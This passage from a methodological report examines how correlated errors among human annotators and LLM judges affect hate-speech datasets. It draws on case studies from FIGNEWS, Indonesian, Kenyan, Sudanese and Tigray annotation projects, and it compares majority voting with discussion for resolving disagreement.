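Measuring r requires knowing the right answers, which are hard to establish for hate speech. Researchers have measured it mainly for LLM judges, language models that give labels in place of people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one English sentence follows from another and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong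 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, some of which used the right answers to set the weights. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Cluster membership is hard to judge from the outside. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 LLM judges to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counted as 3.51 independent judges, and neither model family nor prompt style offered a simple explanation for their shared errors.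 Similarly, hiring annotators from three universities doesn't guarantee three independent views if they all grew up in the capital and follow the same news.

Kohli offers only a rough comparison for people. Ten labels drawn from the 100 for each item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. Those labels came from a large English-language crowd. Labels from three colleagues in one department would presumably be more correlated, but none of these studies measured that.

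Some correlation doesn't come from social ties, since an ambiguous post will mislead strangers too. The formula also describes an average label, while most projects take a majority vote. It gives the loss of precision directly only if all annotators' errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes. The formula is best used to compare ways of recruiting, and an effective number of 1.5 is approximate.

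### Why one cluster cannot reveal its own bias

Suppose annotators score how harmful each post is. Their scores vary for five reasons, and statisticians can estimate how much of the variance each contributes. The shares below are invented.

| Source of variation | Meaning | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Speakers in general find some posts more harmful than others | 40 |
| Cluster | One circle is stricter than another about everything | 5 |
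| Item-by-cluster | One circle is stricter about certain posts, such as insults to its own side | 20 |
| Annotator | One person is stricter than others in the same circle | 10 |
| Residual | Everything else, including slips and one person's reaction to one post | 25 |

A project that recruits from one social circle can't fully separate the circle's influence from other differences in the labels. The circle's general strictness affects every label equally, so it becomes part of the average. Its reactions to particular posts can't be distinguished from differences between the posts themselves. If the annotators all come from a university where everyone finds insults against a rival party mild, the data will show those insults as mild.

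The project therefore attributes 40 + 20 = 60 units of variance to the posts, out of the 95 it can observe, and reports a reliability of 0.63. A new annotator from another circle shares only the item variance (40 units) with the first group, so the reliability across circles is 40/100, or 0.40. Adding posts or more annotators from the first circle would make the 0.63 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.40.

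Having a second circle label the same posts makes it possible to estimate the item-by-cluster variance. Scores from two people in the same circle share 60 units of variance, and scores from two people in different circles share 40, so the item-by-cluster variance is 20 units. The gap between the two circles' average scores gives a first estimate of how much circles differ in general strictness, but it is shaky because it rests on a single comparison.

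These shares also determine r. If the project wants to measure the item part, the other four parts are error. They total 60 units, and members of one circle share 25 of them, so r is 25/60, or about 0.42. Three people from the circle would count as 1.64 independent annotators, and adding more people from the circle could not raise that number above 2.4.

If each circle labels only its own posts, differences between circles again can't be separated from differences between posts. Adding a second circle also doesn't show which labels are right. If students in two cities both miss a rural slur, their labels will match and the error will stay in the item part.

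In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024), research teams labelled Facebook posts about the first months of the war in Gaza for bias and propaganda. The posts were written in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi. Annotators marked about 52% of the Hebrew posts as biased against Palestine and 2.5% as biased against Israel. The organisers thought this plausible for the media of a country at war, but they also suspected that knowing a post came from Hebrew had primed the annotators. Everyone could see the original language, so we can't tell from the labels how much each explanation contributed. The organisers suggested hiding the original language in future and showing only translations.

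### Signs of clusters in Arabic, Hebrew and Indonesian

FIGNEWS also comes close to the design with several circles, because many teams labelled the same posts. In the bias task, 85 annotators in 16 teams chose among seven labels. Average kappa was 0.45 between members of the same team and 0.22 between members of different teams. For propaganda, which six teams labelled, the figures were 0.40 and 0.19.

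In the bias task, the Sina team had the second-widest gap between agreement among its own annotators and agreement with other teams, behind a team that used 21 annotators. Sina's kappa was 0.61 within the team, the third highest of the 16 teams, but 0.12 with other teams, the second lowest. According to *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), its annotators were lawyers, helped by master's students in law and IT at Birzeit University in the West Bank. Someone who saw only the agreement within the team would have ranked its labels among the most dependable in the project.

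In this project at least, a team's internal agreement was almost no guide to its agreement with other teams. Across all 16 teams, the correlation between internal and external kappa is only 0.23, and it falls to −0.10 without one team that agreed with nobody. NLPColab, the team with 21 annotators, had a high internal kappa of 0.79 but also a respectable 0.28 with the other teams.

These results don't isolate the effect of shared background, however. Each team wrote its own guidelines, so its members shared instructions and training as well as an institution, and the shared instructions and training alone could produce the gap between internal and external agreement. The organisers also calculated the two kinds of agreement on different sets of posts, and many annotators relied on machine translation for languages they didn't know. A cleaner test would give every team the same guidelines.

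Indonesian projects have come closer to recording who the annotators are. For *IndoToxic2024*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) asked vulnerable groups, including disabled people, Chinese Indonesians, Christians, and Shia and Ahmadiyya Muslims, to propose annotators, and ended up with 19. Agreement was 0.61 among women, 0.54 among men and 0.58 between women and men, although the researchers had expected less agreement between the sexes than within them. Other shared traits mattered more for some pairs. For example, one woman and one man who agreed unusually often were both disabled and Christian.

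This result is a good reason not to treat every demographic category as a cluster, but it is weak evidence that gender has no effect. The agreement score was Gwet's AC1, which hardly falls when people disagree about rare harmful posts, and only 16% of these texts were toxic. Men marked 19.3% of their texts as toxic and women 13%. That gap is hard to interpret because about half of each person's texts in an early batch mentioned that person's own group, so men and women read different mixes of texts.

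For religion, Susanto and colleagues trained one classifier on labels from Muslim annotators and another on labels from everyone else. They measured each classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Training labels | F1 on Muslim annotators' labels | F1 on other annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim annotators | 0.66 | 0.628 |
| Other annotators | 0.597 | 0.605 |

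Each classifier predicted its own group's labels slightly better than the other group's, which the researchers took as a sign of religious difference. But the classifier trained on Muslims' labels also predicted the other annotators' labels better than the classifier trained on those labels did. Better or more training data would explain this second result more easily than religion would.

The results by topic are more suggestive. On texts about Shia or Ahmadiyya Muslims, the classifier trained on Sunni annotators' labels did about as well as the one trained on Shia or Ahmadiyya annotators' labels, while the one trained on non-Muslims' labels did poorly. The non-Muslims' classifier did much better on texts about LGBTQ+ people or Chinese Indonesians. This pattern fits item-by-cluster variance, in which groups differ more on particular subjects than they do overall. However, only two annotators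 were Shia or Ahmadiyya, so one unusual annotator could have produced much of the pattern.

A follow-up could in principle have tested the effect of party loyalty as well. For *A Multi-Labeled Dataset for Indonesian Discourse*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 people and recorded their religion, ethnicity and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The votes were split almost evenly among the three candidates. However, 55.4% of the 28,477 texts had only one annotator, and for those texts we can't tell whether a label reflects the annotator's politics or the text itself.

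There is even less evidence on dialect. When Ng and colleagues asked their Indonesian annotators about odd test sentences, they learned that the word *dan* ("and") sounded too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. Judging whether a sentence sounds natural is very different from judging whether it is hateful, but annotators from only one city would not have raised this regional difference.

### What larger English pools add

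English datasets have enough annotators to test the effect of background more carefully. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used English preference data in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged which of two AI answers was better. The crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other on 2,885 pairs of answers, but the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of those pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, and the remaining differences involved ties.

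Differences like these can come from ordinary noise as well as from expertise. Suppose two pairs of annotators are drawn from a single pool in which everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time and ties aren't allowed. Among the items where each pair is unanimous, the two pairs will pick opposite winners 11% of the time. If people are right only 70% of the time, the figure is 26%. Jha's two experts disagreed on half of all items, so there was plenty of noise, and the paper gives no figure for two pairs from the same pool. The results show that hiring different people changes many individual labels, but not how many of those changes are due to expertise.

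Both pools of annotators produced the same ranking of six AI models, because most of the differences between their judgments cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that a ranking of ten models would have changed. A harm classifier learns from individual labels, so such differences may not cancel out.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) supplies the baseline that Jha's comparison lacks. It compares agreement between pairs of countries on the same English posts with agreement between randomly formed groups of annotators. Closely related countries agreed more than the random groups, and culturally distant ones agreed significantly less. Singapore tended to differ most. This is better evidence than Jha's that background affects harm labels, because chance differences between groups would affect the random groups too.

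The consequences for users can be larger than the differences between annotators suggest. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used ratings of 102,463 comments by 16,221 people in the United States. Asked about the same comments, women wanted 33% removed and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted 39% removed, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than White respondents. Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators with different mixtures of people. Each comment was kept or removed according to the recorded judgment of one team member who had rated it. They measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group of users was removed.

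A moderation team that was 10% men reduced the toxicity women perceived by 22.5%, while a team that was 90% men reduced it by 12%. When the team matched the US population, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users did worse than other users until about 40% of the moderators were LGB, far above their share of the population.

Part of this effect could be an artefact. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a small group's view of a comment may rest on one person, who may also be the one who decided to remove it. But the pattern also appeared when panels of several moderators judged every comment, with a statistical model filling in the missing decisions. When five moderators decided by majority vote, the LGB share needed for equal protection rose to about 70%. These are simulations with untrained Americans, and the comments over-represent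 cases people disagree on, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to Hausa or Tamil.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for polarization, meaning that the labels for a comment form two separate peaks instead of spreading around one. In four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and the safety of AI answers, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarization. Differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators. One of the four is the dataset Chen and Lee used, so the evidence from the two papers partly overlaps.

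The researchers also found that opposite effects can cancel out. If men find one comment toxic and women another, the two groups may have identical averages while disagreeing about both comments. Two clusters of annotators can therefore have similar overall rates of harm labels without agreeing. In the datasets with about five annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers divided the annotators. They estimate that reliably attributing polarization takes up to 20 annotators per comment, which is more than any language in AfriHate had in its whole pool.

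Political loyalty has similar effects, at least in the United States. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023), Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues told crowd workers they were moderating for a website that was banning political posts. Teams of three labelled each post, all of which came from accounts in a Russian disinformation campaign. Workers' own politics affected how well they recognised political posts, and the best methods for combining their labels took a range of views into account. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Two members of their own team also set the "correct" answers after discussing their disagreements, so the benchmark itself came from a very small group of colleagues.

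### The case for a one-sided pool

The community-run project ALTO recruited only women, the group targeted by the hate it was labelling. The best argument for recruiting only from the targeted group, rather than using a mixed pool, is that a majority vote can make a token representative almost powerless. Suppose three annotators judge independently, and 90% of the targeted group recognise a coded insult but only 10% of other speakers do.

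| Annotators from the targeted group | Majority marks the insult | At least one person marks it |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 3% | 27% |
| One of three | 17% | 92% |
| Two of three | 83% | 99% |
| All three | 97% | 99.9% |

Including one member of the targeted group among three annotators barely helps if the majority decides, because the other two usually outvote the person who understood the insult. For the same reason, Chen and Lee's LGB users needed more representation under majority voting, and the largest ethnic group in a mixed pool can repeatedly outvote the others. A project can recruit mostly from the targeted group or count a single flag as enough, though under the second option every careless flag also becomes a harm label.

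Even members of the same targeted group often disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label English posts containing slurs that some in each community have reclaimed as terms of solidarity, with 100 posts per slur. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. In interviews, annotators attributed some of these differences to their upbringing and experiences.

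Low agreement was also likely here because the annotators had no training, often couldn't tell who had written a post, and were judging reclaimed slurs, which are among the hardest material to judge. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which recruited 828 US annotators to judge posts about eight identity groups, reports somewhat higher alphas, from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. These are still too low to treat three members' judgments as representative of their group.

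The way projects recruit annotators from a targeted group can also draw them from the same social circle. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks of people who work in or study artificial intelligence, and they don't claim that their results apply to the wider communities. In a language with few qualified annotators, an activist organisation or a single university may be the only route to the targeted group. Its members may know the slurs well but share political views that most of the targeted group would reject.

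A one-sided pool is riskiest when both sides of a conflict are targets. Three annotators from one side would probably catch nearly every coded insult against their own people, but for insults against the other side the first row of the table applies, where the majority notices 3%. They may also judge their own side's language leniently, with no one from the other side in the pool to object. If both sides can supply annotators, a panel from each can label the same posts, and the project can publish the two sets of labels separately so that each side can identify insults against its own people without being outvoted.

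## When a small pool disagrees, what is the cause, and does discussion help?

Annotators disagree for four main reasons: slips, gaps in knowledge, unclear categories and real differences of view. All four lower an agreement score in the same way, but they need different remedies. More training won't remove a difference of view, and a clearer rule won't help someone who reads too fast. Publishing two panels' labels side by side makes sense if the panels really see harm differently, but less sense if an annotator clicked the wrong button or didn't know a slur.

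### Telling the four causes apart

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One person gives the same post different labels on different days | Ask the person to label the post again |
| Gap in knowledge | Someone doesn't know a word, event or rule that others know | Supply the missing fact and ask again |
| Unclear category | Disputes pile up at one border, such as offensive against hateful | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
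| Difference of view | People know the same facts, read the rule the same way and still disagree | Ask separately what the rule requires and what the person thinks |

Repeat labelling suits a small pool because it needs no new people. Suppose an annotator labels 200 old posts again a month later, without knowing they are old, and gives 90% of them the same label as before. If there are only two possible labels, this is consistent with someone who has a settled view of every post but accidentally picks the other label about 5% of the time. The first and second labels for a post differ when exactly one of them is accidental, which happens on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 of posts, or about 10%.

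Suppose two such annotators disagree with each other on 30% of posts. If their settled views differ on a share d of posts, their labels will differ on about 90% of those and, because of slips, on about 10% of the rest. So 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.30, and d is 0.25. Their settled views differ on a quarter of the posts, and those differences need an explanation other than carelessness. If the two had disagreed on only 10% of posts, slips could have explained all of the disagreement.

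Annotators who relabel old posts may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A person who misunderstands a word will also misunderstand it a month later, so consistent labels are evidence against carelessness but not against misunderstanding. Because harm is rare, nearly everyone would repeat their labels on a random batch of posts, so the batch should include plenty that at least one person marked harmful. If an annotator changes their labels on only one kind of post, such as jokes about a politician's ethnic group, an unclear category is a more likely cause than tiredness.

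Annotators may lack knowledge of the guidelines as well as the language. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) recruited people who understood Myanmar's politics but weren't necessarily experts on hate speech. The researchers doubted that one remote training session would be enough, so they had each annotator begin by labeling the same posts as a partner. If partners label a post differently, it's quickly clear that one of them may have misread a rule, but not which one.

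Where disagreements fall can help show whether unclear categories are the cause. In the Amharic dataset described in *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), all five annotators agreed on 39% of tweets. They were unanimous on 49% of normal tweets, 38% of hateful ones and 31% of offensive ones. "Offensive" lies between the other two categories, so annotators can disagree about both boundaries. But annotators who differ in strictness would produce the same pattern, so a project can use the clustering to decide where to look, but not to establish the cause.

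*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) used a design that can separate unclear rules from differences of view. For each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, the researchers collected ten judgments from annotators in Arab countries on whether the post broke Facebook's written rules, regardless of the annotators' own views. They also collected ten judgments on whether, in the annotator's own opinion, the post should come down. If annotators agree about what the rule forbids but not about whether the post should come down, they hold different views. If they disagree about the rule despite sharing an opinion on the post, the rule is unclear and needs rewriting. Three annotators can't supply ten judgments per post, but they can still answer both questions.

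Chen and Zhang (2023) choose the remedy item by item. Their annotation tool measures ambiguity separately from disagreement between people. Ambiguous items get more context, while items that people disagree about go to a discussion, which also produces new guidelines for later items.

### Does low agreement mean that the categories are bad?

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 25 dataset portions, each in Hausa, Swahili or French. Only six came with an agreement score for that language's own labels. The lowest, a kappa of 0.13, was for the Kenyan part of the XtremeSpeech dataset, where the annotators were local fact-checkers. They interpret low scores like this as "evidence about taxonomies, not about annotators". They argue that if trained local people can't agree whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the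 borders between those categories probably don't match any distinction the annotators' community makes.

XtremeSpeech is a good test of this claim. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek et al., 2022) describes how 13 independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya gathered and labelled 20,297 passages of extreme speech. Only two of the 13 were Kenyan, both men. The labels were derogatory speech, which crosses the bounds of civility but can generally stay online; exclusionary speech, which calls for or implies excluding a vulnerable group; and dangerous speech, which has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. Passages then went to a second fact-checker, who labelled them without seeing the first one's choice.

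Across the four countries, kappa was 0.23. In the Kenyan data, the final labels for the 5,181 passages were 65% derogatory, 20% exclusionary and 15% dangerous. If both Kenyan annotators used the labels at about those rates, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on roughly 56% of passages, compared with 49% expected by chance.

The best evidence that the categories caused the disagreement is that the fact-checkers agreed much more about which group each passage targeted, with a kappa of 0.69 across the four countries. Careless annotators would have done badly on both questions. Agreement also fell as the categories became more severe, from 78% for derogatory passages to 40% for exclusionary ones and 19% for dangerous ones. Merging exclusionary and dangerous into a single "remove" category raised agreement only to 46%, so the line between what should stay and what should be removed was also unclear.

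But the definition of dangerous speech suggests another explanation. A passage had to meet five conditions:

- it calls for harm
- the speaker has a lot of influence over the audience
- the audience has grievances and fears that the speaker can exploit
- the target group is historically disadvantaged and vulnerable
- the speaker has an influential means of spreading the message

Three of these concern the speaker, the audience or the channel. The first fact-checker had found the passage in its original post, but the second saw only the text. Two people with identical standards could easily disagree if one of them lacked the information needed to apply the definition. Showing the second fact-checker the original post would test this explanation.

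One Kenyan dispute came at least partly from the categories. The two fact-checkers disagreed about passages targeting the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two ethnic groups then in power. One counted them as ethnic minorities because most other groups were pitted against them. The other objected that they were the two most populous groups and not a minority in positions of power. After discussing it, they agreed on a new target label, "large ethnic group".

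The project then sent every passage with the target "ethnic minority" or "indigenous group" back for relabelling, including those on which the two annotators had agreed. This is much better practice than reopening only the disputed passages, which almost certainly raises the agreement score but leaves uncorrected any passage that both annotators put in the wrong category.

The new label let both fact-checkers describe the target accurately, but it didn't settle their underlying disagreement about power in Kenya. Exclusionary speech has to target a vulnerable group, and dangerous speech has to target a historically disadvantaged one. One fact-checker might therefore classify a call to drive Kikuyu families out of a town as dangerous and the other as merely derogatory, whatever they called the target. No wording of the guidelines can remove that disagreement without taking a side.

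Comparisons with other datasets also weaken the claim that categories explain low agreement. The AfriHate project used the same three labels for 15 languages, and its agreement scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, so something besides the categories must have varied. The *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset*, whose 6,451 posts are mostly Kenyan, reports 0.72 for three annotators with a background in linguistics or communications, after two days of training and a pilot on 500 samples. XtremeSpeech's Kenyan passages scored only 0.13, but the Kiswahili score uses free-marginal kappa. That formula would raise the XtremeSpeech score to about 0.33, given 56% agreement among three categories, which accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The Kiswahili project also included neutral posts, which are easier to recognise, whereas XtremeSpeech annotators judged only how extreme each passage was. Only 405 of the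 Kenyan passages in XtremeSpeech are purely in Swahili, and the rest are in English or mix the two languages, so 0.13 is a poor measure of agreement on Swahili.

Some disagreement goes away with practice. Onyango and colleagues (2024) merged three earlier collections into a Swahili dataset of 101,014 items on political hate speech. According to Onuoha and colleagues, the dataset's kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of labelling, about a fifth of the distance to perfect agreement. At least part of the early disagreement was therefore probably not a fixed difference of view. The annotators may have learned the guidelines or picked up one another's habits, the project may have improved the guidelines, or the later tweets may have been easier. If the annotators relabelled the first round's tweets at the end and kappa rose there too, that would rule out easier tweets as the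 explanation.

Many of the same tweets also appear in AfriHate and other Swahili datasets under different categories. Onuoha and colleagues point out that this overlap is a natural experiment for testing how much a judgment depends on the categories rather than the text. The experiment would be cleaner if the same people applied each set of categories, because differences between annotators could also change the labels.

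A low agreement score alone is weak evidence that the categories are flawed. The evidence becomes strong if annotators repeat their own labels a month later, see the same context, agree on other questions about the same posts, and stop disagreeing once someone redefines the boundary between categories. In XtremeSpeech, the high agreement about targets makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but missing context could still explain the disagreement. Two fact-checkers are also too few to show which distinctions people across a whole country make.

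### Seven experts on the war in Tigray

The 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region in northern Ethiopia, killed hundreds of thousands of people. *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), by researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities, examines how seven experts judged posts about the war. Its lead author describes the experts as activists, journalists and a former content moderator (Ali, 2026, *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*). They were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*.

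Over four months, the seven annotators labelled 340 posts from 5.5 million that keyword searches had found on Twitter. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, explains that they received 55 random posts a week so that nobody would spend more than an hour a week reading them. They used a codebook based on X's own policies on hateful conduct, violent speech, abuse and related harms. They recorded the reason for each disagreement, then chose a final label after discussion.

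The seven experts were well qualified and could take their time, but they disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% even after five discussion meetings. Published summaries of the study don't make clear whether the 40% refers to posts the experts had discussed or to new posts they labelled separately in later rounds. If the posts were new, the meetings changed how the experts judged posts they had never discussed, which would be the more impressive result.

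Iyer reports that 51% of majority-vote labels differed from the labels annotators reached through discussion. If that is a share of all posts, and undisputed posts kept their labels, discussion overturned the majority in about 72% of the disputed posts, which made up 71% of the total. If it is a share of disputed posts only, discussion changed the labels of about 36% of all posts. Both shares are large, but the codebook had several categories, so some of these changes may have moved a post from one kind of violation to another without affecting whether a platform should remove it.

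The 51% is also not evidence of which method gave better labels, because the study had no independent record of the right answers. The individual disputes are more informative.

Only some of the experts flagged a post that read, in translation from Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches". To recognise it as genocidal, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. One expert missed the reference because they had been in Tigray during the communications blackout and had not seen how people wrote about the violence online. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving harmful posts, recognised it at once. This gap in knowledge was unexpected, since the expert who missed the reference had been closer to the violence. A project that recruited only by place of origin would have considered that expert better qualified.

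Labeling a post with the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre also required a fact from outside the text. The experts labeled it denial of a violent event because survivors had described the massacre and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated it. An annotator who has never heard of Axum can look this up without having to defer to another annotator.

"Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, is harder to judge. Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a political party, but allAfrica reports that Tigrayans do not. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic form of the word to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Whether the word refers to the party or to Tigrayans in general affects the label because, as Ali notes, a platform may protect an ethnic group from attacks that it would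 allow against a party. The experts learned of these meanings only when they discussed why they had given different labels to a post containing the word.

The discussion filled a gap in knowledge, but it only partly settled how to label posts like this. Someone who knows all the meanings of "Woyane" still has to decide which one the writer intended, and two informed people can disagree. Majority voting would have been a poor way to decide, since most voters might have known only one meaning.

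Other disputes came from the codebook. The experts struggled to agree on whether a post was dehumanising, and some felt the codebook lacked new words that people were using to dehumanise certain groups. Professional background also mattered, with journalists better at spotting misinformation and advocates who worked on the ground better at spotting slurs against particular communities. In a pool with both, a lone dissenter will sometimes be the only annotator who knows the relevant fact.

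### Votes that the larger group wins

The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators who had worked on African content. (Ali calls them current moderators, and Iyer calls them former.) All had worked for a large platform through the same outsourcing company, which settled disagreements by majority vote. According to the study, the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won these votes, whether or not it was right.

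This is testimony about the votes, not a count of them, so it can't show how often the minority was right. The complaint is still plausible, because Tigray has only about 6% of Ethiopia's population. If a company drew seven moderators at random from the whole country, there would be a 65% chance (0.94⁷) that none came from Tigray and about a 1 in 2,550 chance that four or more did. When people from Tigray knew something about a post that other Ethiopians didn't, the vote would almost always go against them.

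Discussion could correct this, but the interviewees had few chances for it. Platform representatives usually had the final say, and Iyer writes that moderators' objections often had little influence. Companies also penalised moderators whose accuracy fell below the standard, and the study concludes that this discourages the more knowledgeable ones from raising disagreements. If the majority's label counts as correct, a moderator who understands "Woyane" and labels it correctly loses accuracy points when outvoted.

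### Peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026) built discussion into the annotation from the start. Six collaborators in Kenya and five in Sudan helped decide what to detect, wrote the guidelines and labelled the posts. The Kenyan team chose polarisation between groups, which included stereotyping, dehumanisation and calls to violence, while the Sudanese team chose hate speech.

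At least three people independently labelled each post as not harmful (0), potentially harmful (1) or definitely harmful (2). They could also mark a post for review if the definitions didn't seem to fit it. When a post was labelled harmful, the rest of the group also looked at it. After each round, the group met online to discuss the posts with the most disagreement and those marked for review. They then updated the labels and put some of the discussed posts back into later rounds.

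The review rule concentrates effort on the few posts where it matters most. In Kenya, only 70 of the 5,653 training posts (1.2%) were ultimately labelled polarising, compared with 8.5% in Sudan. The additional annotators can catch the mistake when the first three wrongly mark a post harmful, but they never see a coded insult that all three missed unless someone marked the post for review.

Ties also lowered the labels, because a tied post received the lower of the tied labels. The researchers chose this rule so they could present their figures as a lower bound on the amount of harmful speech. If two of five annotators chose "not", two chose "potentially" and one chose "definitely", the post counted as not harmful, although three of the five saw at least potential harm in it. The Amharic project in *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* instead chose "hate" when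 it tied with another label at two votes each. A tweet with two votes for "hate", two for "normal" and one for "offensive" would therefore count as hateful in the Amharic data, but with equivalent votes it would count as not harmful in the Sudan data.

Both rules are defensible. A peacebuilder who wants to avoid exaggerating tensions has good reason to choose the cautious one, and someone looking for early warnings of violence might prefer the other. But a developer who combines the two datasets without noticing the difference would train a classifier on contradictory labels for the same kind of dispute.

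In interviews afterwards, participants consistently named the discussion sessions among the most valuable parts of the work. People from different professions who had reached opposite conclusions about the same post had to explain why. Several concluded that their own experience and ideology inevitably shaped their labels, especially in Sudan, where they were reading about an ongoing war in their own country. An Arabic expression meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to be used there to express ethnic hatred, and even a native speaker who wasn't following the online conversation closely would have missed it. Cheboi and colleagues advise other projects not to settle disagreements by majority vote or discard them as noise.

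It is less clear that the process produced better labels. The white paper points to the classifiers trained on them:

| Classifier | Harmful test posts it found | Flagged posts that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, trained on the group's labels | 39% of 355 | 43% |
| Sudan, best general Arabic model | 26% of 355 | 29% |
| Sudan, keyword search | 10% of 355 | 13% |
| Kenya, trained on the group's labels | 16% of 64 | 37% |
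| Kenya, best general polarisation model | 33% of 64 | 24% |

The Sudanese classifier clearly outperformed the general models. But the same five people labelled its training posts and decided which test posts were harmful, so any blind spot or political leaning they shared would favour their classifier. In Kenya, the group's classifier found 10 of the 64 polarising posts and the general model found 21. The general model raised more false alarms but still had the higher overall score. With only 70 training examples, this result is weak evidence for or against discussion. A fairer test would use labels from local experts who had taken no part in the meetings.

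### Learning or conformity?

People can also agree after a discussion because they are tired, want to get on with one another or heard the most senior person speak first. The Kenyan group brought together staff from civil society organisations, the media and government bodies, including a peacebuilding committee at the Ministry of Interior. Someone from a small organisation might hesitate to tell an official that a post by the governing party's supporters was dehumanising. Nothing in the interviews suggests this happened, but it would be hard to detect from the final labels.

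Whether discussion resolves disagreement also depends on the instructions. For *The ParlaSent Multilingual Training Dataset for Sentiment Identification in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2023), pairs of annotators labelled the sentiment of sentences from parliamentary debates, then reconciled their own disagreements. Only a handful of disagreements in each dataset needed an outside reviewer. Labelling sentiment is a different task from judging harm, but the result suggests that two people whose job is to reach agreement usually will.

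The earlier example of three annotators who are each right on 80% of posts and make independent errors also shows how little we can learn from the final agreement.

| What happens | Posts with a unanimous final label | Labels that are right | Labels that differ from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| They vote and don't discuss | 52% | 89.6% | none |
| All defer to the same senior member | 100% | 80% | 16% |
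| Anyone who is right persuades the others | 100% | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| Anyone who is wrong persuades the others | 100% | 51.2% | 38.4% |

After discussion, the annotators agree perfectly in every case, but their labels range from nearly all correct to barely better than chance. When annotators defer to one person, they adopt that person's mistakes, and the labels are worse than a vote would have produced.

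The last column shows that, in this example, discussion overturns the most votes when it does the most damage, so the Tigray study's 51% should be read with caution. Discussion can also overturn many votes correctly when the relevant knowledge is rare. Suppose each annotator recognises only 30% of the coded insults in a set of posts, and anyone who recognises one persuades the others. A majority vote would catch 22% of the insults and discussion 66%, so discussion would rightly overturn the vote on 44% of them. "Clean the cockroaches" and "Woyane" suggest that Tigray was closer to this second situation. Even so, a large number of overturned votes can come from either learning or conformity.

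Iyer mentions that one annotator sometimes convinced all the others. That is a good sign if the annotator knew the subject best, for example if the person who had archived wartime posts won the argument about cockroaches and a journalist won the one about a fabricated report. If the same person won every argument whatever the subject, the others were more likely deferring. A project can check this with little extra work by recording everyone's label before the meeting, the final label and the reason for each change.

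*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of public deliberation in organised small groups, separates three measures of opinion change that could help here: whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group became more or less spread out, and whether those with extreme views drifted toward the average. Agreement scores capture only something like the second. If the strictest and most lenient annotators both move to the middle on every post, they may be compromising, but if they move on some posts and hold firm on others, they are more likely to be responding to arguments about those posts.

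Four further tests would help to separate learning from conformity:

- Annotators label the discussed posts again, alone and some weeks later. Someone who gave in to end the meeting may go back to their first answer. Memory can blur the result, so steady labels are weaker evidence of learning than reversals are of conformity.
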